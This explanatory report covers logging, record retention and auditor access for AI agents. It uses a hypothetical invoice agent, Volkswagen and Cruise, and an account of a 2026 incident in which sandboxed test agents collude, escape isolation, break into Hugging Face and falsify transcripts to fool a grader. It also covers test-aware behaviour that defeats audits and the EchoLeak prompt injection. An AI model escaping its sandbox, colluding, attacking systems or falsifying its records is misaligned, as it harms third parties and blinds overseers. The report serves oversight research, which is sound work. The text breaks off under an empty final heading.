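# Regulating logging, tool access and evidence preservation for AI auditability

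## Logs, tools and audits: the basic concepts

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can establish, from the available evidence, what an AI system did and whether claims about it are true. Most of that evidence is logs, which are records of events that a system makes automatically as it runs. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for collecting data on accidents and near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the equivalents for AI as only now emerging, and some of them as underdeveloped.

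An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It can search a mailbox, run code or move money, so its actions often affect systems other than its own, and several organisations may each hold part of the record of what happened. The developer trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system, which is often built by another company. A cloud host rents out the computers that run the deployer's software, and tool providers operate the services the agent acts on, such as email or banking.

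### One invoice, from request to payment

A hypothetical furniture importer, the deployer, uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the importer's software reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. An employee types a request to pay the March invoice from a supplier called Marlow Timber.

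The importer's software sends the model this request, along with a list of available tools and the importer's standing instructions (pay only approved suppliers, and nothing above £5,000 without a manager's approval). The model first writes a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model produces before it acts or answers. It then makes a tool call, a request to do something outside the model, to get the invoice from the mailbox. The invoice is for £4,800 and has new bank details at the bottom. With a second tool call, the model looks up Marlow Timber in the accounting system, which lists the supplier as approved but shows the old account number. With a third, it instructs the bank to send £4,800 to the new account. The bank's system returns "accepted", and the agent tells the employee in its final message that it has paid the invoice. Six weeks later, Marlow Timber writes to say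 that it hasn't received the money.

The model itself never accessed the mailbox or the bank; the importer's software did the fetching and the paying. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes five steps: the application sends the model a request with a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the code, the application sends back the result, and the model either answers or makes another call. The tool interface is the software boundary at which a tool call becomes an action. The request and the action are separate events because the software can refuse a call, change it or fail halfway through. Each result carries an identifier that ties it to the call that prompted it, so an examiner can later match the two.

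| Step | Record it can leave | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Request, standing instructions, tool list | Full text of the model's input | Importer and developer |
| Chain of thought | Raw reasoning text, or a summary of it | Developer (raw text); importer (summary) |
| Tool call 1: fetch the invoice | The call, the returned document, an entry for access to the mailbox | Importer, developer, email provider |
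| Tool call 2: look up the supplier | The query, the supplier's details as they stood that day | Importer, developer, accounting-software provider |
| Tool call 3: send the payment | The payment instruction, the bank's reply, the transaction itself | Importer and developer (instruction and reply); bank (all of it) |
| Final message | Text shown to the employee | Importer and developer |
| The whole run | Sign-ins, network connections, machine start and stop times | Cloud host |

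The developer appears beside the tool calls because each result goes back to the model as new input. But the developer's copy contains only what the importer's software sent. If that software misreported the bank's reply, the developer's log would contain the same error.

The transcript of an agent run consists of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Even a complete transcript may not show whether the agent completed its task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the importer's case, the outcome is recorded in the bank's ledger.

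### What each holder is missing

The importer will want to know why the agent chose the new account. The agent may have overlooked the mismatch, or noticed it and treated the invoice as the more recent source. Or the invoice may have contained a prompt injection, which is text planted to redirect an agent that reads it. Each explanation requires a different fix, and the chain of thought is the most likely place to find a clue.

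The importer probably does not have the model's raw reasoning. Customers who use OpenAI's models over the API cannot see it, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. They can see how much reasoning there was, since they pay for it, and can read a summary if their software requested one. Some customers also store an encrypted copy to pass back to the model on the next step, but they cannot read it. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, so even the raw text has limits as evidence.

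So the developer usually holds the fullest record of what happened in the model, but often not for long. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse of its API, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can opt for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reaffirmed this arrangement. The company has also been testing automated checks that look for misuse across a customer's related requests and report only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI. If the furniture importer had Zero Data Retention, a readable chain of thought for the Marlow Timber payment might not survive anywhere.

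Tool providers set their own terms for keeping records. OpenAI, for example, notes that data sent to a third-party tool server falls under that third party's retention policy. Some facts do not appear in any transcript. Ezell and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent whose screen snapshots may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. A deployer may also not have logged its side of the interaction. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, requires a tool's server to check the tool's inputs but only recommends that the software making the call log tool use "for audit purposes".

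### From a log to evidence

Engineers keep many logs to find faults. A line such as "payment tool: ok, 212 ms" may be all they need, since it shows that the call succeeded and how long it took, even though it omits the account number. Engineers can also drop fields that cost too much to store, overwrite old entries or change the format from one month to the next, because the people who read these logs know the system and can ask each other questions.

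An outside examiner lacks that background and cannot assume the company is acting in good faith, so the examiner needs the entry for the payment to include the time, the model version, the full instruction with its account number, the credentials the agent used and the bank's reply. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep details of the tool's state before, during and after the interaction. They want incident reports to include settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in a model's output, so an investigator can try to re-run the episode.

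The examiner also needs some reason to believe that nobody has removed or rewritten entries. A tamper-evident record is one in which later changes are detectable, though not necessarily preventable. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes ordinary logging from "evidence production designed for the auditor, the regulator, and the incident responder". (Tallam's word for such record-making is "audit", as in the engineers' phrase "audit log". An audit in the sense used below is something people do with the records afterwards.)

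False log entries can come from AI agents as well as from the company. The evaluation organisation METR examined transcripts from the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reported that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents made the transcripts show different commands from the ones they had run.

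Evidence reaches an outsider in four stages: somebody records it, somebody keeps it, the holder discloses it, and the outsider understands it. Any of these stages could fail for evidence about the Marlow Timber payment.

The importer fails to record the reasoning if its software never requests a summary of it. The importer's files then contain no reasoning, and none can be added later.

Whether a record still exists when it is needed depends first on the retention period, the time for which a holder must ordinarily keep it. Marlow Timber complained after six weeks, so a developer that deletes prompts and responses after 30 days would have lost its copy twelve days before anyone knew there was a problem. Holders sometimes keep certain records longer. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default but for up to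 two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. A preservation duty, by contrast, prohibits deleting or altering records once someone knows of or expects an incident or investigation.

Companies may hold records of an AI incident that outsiders never see. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, so they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could tell from public information that Copilot's defences had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need the logs, the model's reasoning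 and documentation of the defences before and after Microsoft's repair to find out.

The last stage is harder than it may seem. "Accepted" in the bank's reply might mean that the money has moved or only that the instruction has been queued, and an examiner without the bank's documentation could misread it. Volume can also be a problem. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

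### Audits, evaluations and investigations

Audits, evaluations and investigations of AI systems serve different purposes, though the terms overlap. An audit is an examination by someone independent of the developer, made against stated criteria or claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as covering an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so the auditor examines the company as much as its software. AI engineers usually use "evaluation" to mean a test in which someone gives a model or an agent an input and applies a grading rule to the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the word more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An investigation starts from an event and works back to its causes.

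An evaluator of the invoice agent might build 200 test invoices, put altered bank details on fifty of them and count how often the agent pays the wrong account, running each test several times because a model's output varies. An auditor might check a year's alerts about suspicious payments against the review records to test the developer's claim that its staff review every such alert within a day. An investigator would ask why this £4,800 payment went to this account.

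These jobs depend on existing records to very different degrees. The evaluator creates evidence with every test and can always run more. The auditor needs files that cover a whole period and some assurance that the company has not left any out. The investigator depends on records most, because the event happened only once. Re-running it requires the same model version, settings and inputs, and if nobody kept those, the investigator can only approximate it.

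Passing one kind of examination also does not guarantee passing another. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction error", which means judging a whole organisation by one component. An agent could pass all 200 tests even if the company using it sets no limit on the payments it can make.

The phrase "tool access" has two senses. The first concerns an agent's tool interface. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent as having "excessive tool access" when it has more tools than its task needs, which an attacker could exploit. The second is auditor access, meaning what an outside examiner may read, run, query and ask. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides auditor access into access to infrastructure, personnel and documentation. It ranges from sending a model questions over an API to working inside the developer's offices. In the importer's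 case, the agent had access to the bank's payment service, while an auditor might have access to the log of what the agent did there but no power to make payments.

### Behaviour before release

The invoice case involved a released model and several organisations, each with its own records. Suppose instead that the developer had tried the agent with a simulated bank in its own finance department, months before offering the model to any customer. The developer would then also be the deployer and the tool provider, and almost every entry in the last column of the table would be the same company.

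Charnock and colleagues write that developers of the most capable models increasingly use them internally, including to automate parts of their own AI research. Some of these systems may never be released, or may go only to selected customers, and Brundage and colleagues point out that this limits what anyone can learn from testing public products. Outside evaluators do sometimes test models before release, mostly over an API. These tests show how a model responds to the evaluator's inputs, but not what the company's own agents have done internally, what permissions they had or whether anyone read the alerts they set off.

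A cloud host might know that its machines were busy. Another company might find traces if a developer's internal agent reached its systems, as happened to Hugging Face. For behaviour that stays inside the developer's systems, an outsider has only the developer's records and whatever its staff can add.

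## How control of the records can weaken outside detection

A developer that tests a payment agent in its own finance department also decides how much outsiders can later learn about the trial. It chooses which events to log, how long to keep the logs, which logs to share, which model to offer for outside testing and what the testers may publish. The developer can have legitimate reasons to give outsiders less in each case, but a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons.

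### What the developer logs, keeps and shares

Full logging costs money and creates risks. A complete record of the finance agent's work would gather every invoice, salary and bank account it looked up in one place, where a thief could find them all. The developer might therefore log only that each payment call succeeded. It might also do this because someone suspects that the agent sometimes ignores payment limits and doesn't want a record of it. In either case, the evidence would be missing without anyone having lied or deleted anything. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance with the rules in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

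Even when logs exist, they may lose detail or be deleted early. Summaries save storage and remove personal details, and early deletion limits the damage from a break-in. But whoever writes the summary chooses what to keep. "Paid 212 invoices, corrected 3" could accurately describe a week in which the agent overrode three fraud warnings. An outsider who asks in June for the full transcripts from March may be told that the developer routinely deletes them after 30 days. That answer could be true whether the developer chose 30 days to protect privacy or because complaints usually take longer. The date of the policy gives some evidence of the motive, since shortening the retention period the week after an incident is more suspicious than having set it years before.

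Someone has to choose which records an auditor sees. If the developer chooses, it may leave out a month of logs because they contain customers' names, trade secrets or details of unrepaired security holes, or because they show that something went wrong. Even careful privacy protection can distort what an audit reveals. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an audit service that adds random noise to the statistics it publishes, such as error rates for different groups. The noise protects the people in the data, but it also gives the developer a reason to neglect problems that the published figures would barely show.

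Outsiders can be at a disadvantage even when they choose what to look at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public Ad Library for scam advertisements. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what the regulators would find, according to Reuters. Each deletion looked like compliance, but scams outside those searches could stay up. The paper also lists studies that went wrong for reasons that may have been innocent. For example, Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, and some of the data that companies eventually shared contained errors that undermined published research.

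### Which model testers get, and what they may publish

An outside evaluator may receive a different model from the one users get. If the final version isn't ready, the developer has to offer an earlier one. After release, the developer may change safety filters or default settings to fix a fault or save money. It could also give the evaluator the version it expects to do best.

Developers also often have a say in what testers publish. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders usually get non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Redacting a report is justified when it conceals a security vulnerability but not when it hides an embarrassing result, and readers of the redacted version can't tell why the text was removed.

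A trusted reader of the full text can reduce this problem. Anthropic let METR read both the full and redacted versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, and judged that concerns about misuse and commercial sensitivity justified the redactions on balance. METR also persuaded Anthropic to publish more about how the models compared with earlier ones. The public still had to trust METR about what the redacted passages contained. METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which it expected its assessment to depend, but could not publish the answers.

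### A rough calculation

A simple illustrative model shows how losses at different stages combine. Suppose that outsiders detect an episode of misbehaviour only if evidence of it is recorded, kept, disclosed and recognised, and that the chances of passing these four stages are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively. If the stages are independent, the chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%, even though no stage loses more than 40% of the episodes that reach it.

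| Change to the model | Recorded | Kept | Disclosed | Recognised | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Better examiners | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Better records and disclosure | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 51% |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 77% |

Better examiners help a lot here, but they can only work on what reaches them. Even examiners who never missed anything would detect just 50% of episodes if the first three numbers stayed the same. (The numbers are invented, and others would change which improvement helps most.)

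The independence assumption is the weak point, because a developer has most reason to withhold records of the worst episodes. Suppose half of all episodes are trivial and half are serious, and the developer discloses the records of all the trivial ones but only 40% of the serious ones. The average disclosure rate is still 70% and overall detection is still 30%, but outsiders now detect only about 17% of the serious episodes.

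Withholding transcripts also weakens random sampling. Suppose 1% of the transcripts in a large pool are bad, and an auditor draws 100 at random. If the auditor recognises every bad transcript, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the developer withholds enough bad transcripts to halve the rate, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. For an auditor who recognises only 60% of bad transcripts, the chance falls from about 45% to about 26%.

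Reading 200 transcripts from the thinned pool would restore the first auditor's 63% chance of finding at least one bad transcript, but only an auditor who suspected the withholding would know to read that many. Finding nothing in the first 100 would be weak grounds for suspicion, since that happens 37% of the time even when the pool is complete. If the developer removes every bad transcript, the auditor can't find one however many transcripts they read.

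### What research on uncooperative firms proves

Some of these limits hold however skilled the auditor is. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) apply a standard statistical result to audits of AI agents. They compare a world where an update to an agent is safe with one where it is harmful. If both worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities, the auditor will approve, block and abstain at the same rates in both.

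If an auditor declines to decide with probability r, the chances of approving and blocking add up to 1 − r, so one of them must be at least (1 − r)/2. Approving is an error in the harmful world and blocking is an error in the safe one. An auditor who declines 20% of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds.

Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs of simulated worlds, and all nine decision rules they tried gave the same answers for both worlds in every pair. Fresh data on what happened after the update did separate the worlds, but doing so could take thousands of observations, and more when the affected group was rare or the harm was close to the permitted level. Because Behera and Payal designed the pairs to be indistinguishable, the experiment can't show how often real auditors face this problem.

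If an honest developer and an evasive one have the same 30-day retention policy and hand over the same files, an auditor can't tell their motives apart by studying those files more closely. The auditor needs evidence from another source, such as an employee, a bank or a measurement that the developer doesn't control.

A firm can also change its answers during a test. Godinot and colleagues analyse a regulator who checks whether a company's yes-or-no decision system favours one group over another. If the test covers 400 people, split evenly between the groups, the company can hide a gap one percentage point above the legal limit by changing just two answers. The regulator can include cases for which it already knows the system's true answers. But by their formula, five such cases, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed by the firm, would expose the two changes only about 2% of the time.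 *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) likewise concludes that an auditor needs independent knowledge of what the answers should look like. Both analyses assume the worst case, in which the firm can identify the auditor's questions and is willing to cheat. They show what cheating an audit could miss, but don't estimate how often firms cheat.

Asking more questions doesn't help if the system behaves better whenever it recognises a test. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) models a system with a true failure rate of p that recognises a test question with probability d. On questions it recognises, its failure rate falls by a fraction ε. The audit then measures p(1 − dε) on average. With a true failure rate of 2%, d at 0.8 and ε at 0.75, it measures 0.8%, and a bigger test only makes the auditor more confident in that figure. Random sampling from real use removes the bias, provided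 that the system can't tell which cases the auditor has chosen. But real use is what the developer's logs record, so the auditor again needs those logs to be complete. (Cryptography can help to hide the auditor's choice. In experiments by Godinot and colleagues, it often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation.)

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

An audit result can become inaccurate within a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, providers had retired two by September 2026, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. It still favoured founders from elite universities,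 but by about a fifth less than before.

Customers cannot tell from a model's replies that the provider has changed it. Facchini found notice periods in providers' documents ranging from none to six months, and providers had failed to meet them in both cases that could be checked. This can happen without bad faith, since competition gives providers constant reasons to update and replace their models.

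Some sellers may also serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests based only on a model's text output were weak at spotting subtle substitutions. They noted that a provider might switch models just because its servers were busy.

Tests have improved since then, but legitimate changes to a service can still mislead them. Most methods compare a service's answers with those of the advertised model in one standard configuration, but an honest provider may have switched off the model's reasoning mode or added its own instructions. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell AI coding agents and found that some legitimate changes of this kind altered an agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a modified copy did. All six existing methods it tested falsely accused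 honest providers in some configurations. More data can make this worse, because it makes a test better at detecting harmless differences. When the study used part of its own evidence in the conventional way, quadrupling the amount of that evidence raised the rate of false accusations from about 24% to 37%.

They propose agreeing on a list of permitted configurations and testing whether any one of them could explain all the answers. This test kept false accusations within the intended limit in all 18 experimental settings and caught almost every kind of substitute, but it missed some models that blended the advertised model with a closely related one. *API-TAIL* (2026) can detect sellers who divert only a small fraction of requests to a cheaper model, using relatively few queries.

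An outsider can now often tell whether a reseller is serving the advertised model, but checking the developer is harder. The method of Lu and colleagues needs genuine answers from the model for comparison. These can come from the model's published weights, but if the weights are private, they must come from the developer's own service, so an auditor checking that service has no independent reference. An evaluator who saved the model's answers before release could later compare them with the public service's answers, but would still need the developer to disclose which settings it had changed since. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that an audit able to rule out significant deception by the company was not yet feasible.

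### Volkswagen's emissions tests

A company that knows exactly how regulators will test its product can design it to behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how, from 2006, the company's engineers worked on a diesel engine to meet stricter American pollution limits. They decided that they couldn't meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test. The cars met the limits during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

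The first public evidence came from measurements that Volkswagen didn't control. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests that showed much higher emissions than the laboratory tests did. Regulators then questioned the company for more than 18 months, and its employees responded with data and presentations meant to suggest innocent mechanical faults. Such faults do happen, so the regulators had to ask increasingly specific questions and run their own tests to rule them out. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* reports that a single employee had confirmed the cheating to the authorities, against supervisors' instructions.

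Burr & Forman's *VW's $4.3BN Plea to Obstruction for Botched Litigation Hold*, a law firm's summary of the facts Volkswagen accepted, describes how an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and recommended that they check what they had. The company issued the order in the United States on 28 August 2015 and in Germany on 1 September. On 10 March 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice based the obstruction charge on the destruction of documents.

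### Cruise's crash video

The crucial record survived in the case of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The vehicle ran over her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of all this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated for Cruise and General Motors. It found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, according to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

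The employees who briefed the federal road-safety agency that morning didn't mention the dragging, and when they tried to play the video, technical problems kept that part from showing. The written report Cruise submitted that afternoon also left it out, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent the agency the full video the same day, but didn't correct the written account in its next report, ten days after the crash. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless vehicles and complained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

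The official findings on Cruise's intentions are hard to reconcile. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It found that staff had meant to let the "video speak for itself" and that managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators. According to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), the firm did not conclude that Cruise had misled them on purpose. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid prosecution if it meets certain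 conditions.

Even with full access to Cruise's files, Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version of the video the company had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. It could see who had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that revealed the dragging. A regulator with an incomplete written report and a frozen video would have been far less likely to work out what Cruise's staff intended.

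Both cases support the claim that companies under pressure may withhold damaging evidence, though Volkswagen does so more clearly than Cruise. They are poor evidence of how common this is. The public knows about them because the authorities found out, and a company that discloses everything promptly rarely becomes a famous case.

### Why developers want good records

Developers also have their own reasons to keep good logs. A security team needs them to spot an intruder and work out what the intruder took, and engineers need them to find out why an agent paid the wrong account. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI still had transcripts of it, although METR's access was limited.

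Records can also help a company in court. A developer without logs will struggle to show that its agent stayed within its limits, or that a customer's software caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces legal exposure for careful developers. They cite nuclear industry research, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can lower its liability and make insurance easier to get. In explaining its settlement with Cruise, the U.S. Department of Justice credited the company for conducting a thorough internal investigation and publishing the findings, while Volkswagen's destruction of documents led to a separate criminal conviction.

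These incentives are strongest for recording and keeping evidence. A security team can use a log that no outsider sees, and a company's lawyers can wait to see whether the records help the company before offering them to anyone. A careless developer may also expect its records to hurt it more than they help. In the illustrative model, if self-interest raised the chances of recording and keeping evidence to 0.95 each but left disclosure at 0.7 and recognition at 0.6, the chance of detection would rise only from 30% to about 38%.

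## What outside investigators could see after the 2026 Hugging Face attack

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to read the transcripts it had kept. The three learned far more than they could have from public information, but OpenAI decided at each stage what they could see.

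### The attack

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran about 95% of the agents involved in the attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access.

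OpenAI's technical report on the incident counts 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they found one another through Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. From 8 July they used it as a message board, and they also reached the internet through it. There they obtained exposed Hugging Face login credentials. On 11 July they began breaking into the company's servers, and about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined in. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

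OpenAI did not know about any of this when Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, an alert about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to a set of stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Hugging Face's records therefore helped to identify the attacker. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no victim's records to compare with OpenAI's.

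### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR had recently urged AI companies to log incidents like this systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. On 29 July, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI. The planned two days on OpenAI's premises grew to six days over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free API credits, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth to analyse the data.

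The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate significantly?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resemble questions in METR's earlier proposal for investigations of this kind, but three more from that proposal are missing: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned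 repairs.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates are sensible for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. The investigators also could not check whether a model had gained administrator access before 26 June, because earlier activity was out of scope.

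The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms at a high level, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. To limit the harm redactions could do, METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had not removed anything important without the text saying so. METR had made a similar public comment about Anthropic's redactions a year earlier. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators made changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

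### How the evidence grew

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million | The full board records arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | All 1.2 million entries | The transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 from a new search, about 1,300 in all | All 1.2 million entries | Small gaps in most transcripts |

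Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit the board. The entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files when reassembled.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. Such a search finds the agents whose part in the attack is easiest to recognise. After the first visit, the investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full data would take substantially longer to put together.

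During the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three in the transcripts. OpenAI later found six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

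OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the main message board. This selection rule was much better because anyone could understand it and it did not require judging which agents mattered.

The larger set led to two discoveries that a report based on the two days originally planned would not have contained. METR learned that agents had successfully falsified some records of their tool calls, which an earlier search for deception had missed. The investigators also learned that they had misread "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

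### How complete the final evidence was

To measure the coverage of the final set, the investigators again drew 100 random messages, excluding file fragments, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the exact action that wrote each one. They found it for 93 messages. For six others, they identified a likely author in the set but could not find the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing that part. One message remained unexplained.

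METR concluded that agents in the set were behind well over 95% of the board's activity, since 99 of the 100 messages came from them. It could find the action itself in only 93 cases, so it concluded that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity. Because the sample was fairly small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' machines had reset, suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of the activity, which is consistent with that range.

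Message tracing can only measure coverage of messages on the main board, and OpenAI also used that board's name to search for transcripts. An agent that helped to attack Hugging Face but communicated only by other means would therefore be missing from both the transcripts and the test of their completeness. Agents did use other channels, for example by passing files through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. This was consistent with METR's understanding, but METR had not examined the figure carefully. METR's searches of the transcripts suggested that channels outside Artifactory carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

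Agents could also have altered the board before anyone copied it. They had obtained administrator access to the server by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators saw several attempts to edit or delete messages and none that succeeded, but they had no transcripts from after 13 July to check the week before the copy.

### What was missing, and why

#### Losses caused by agents

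METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). All of them were small tests and easy to spot. The agents aimed to fool an automated grader that they believed would read their transcripts, although OpenAI wasn't using one. They showed very little interest in deceiving human readers.

The real number of falsified transcripts is probably higher, because the search missed at least one that the investigators found by other means. Skilful falsifications would also be harder to detect. METR doubts that large-scale tampering went unnoticed, because it would have expected to see cases of intermediate severity too, and it saw none. That argument is reasonable, but a second record of the same commands to compare with the first would be stronger evidence.

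#### Losses in ordinary operation

The agents' machines sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript along with the agent's memory of it. Most transcripts were missing a little activity. Some also stopped early, and the investigators could not establish why.

The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions, even though many ran for days. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from times that happened to appear in what an agent saw, such as a website's reply. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from their neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI did retrieve the exact times of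 20 actions as a check, so at least some of this information existed but was hard to retrieve.

#### Losses caused by repairs

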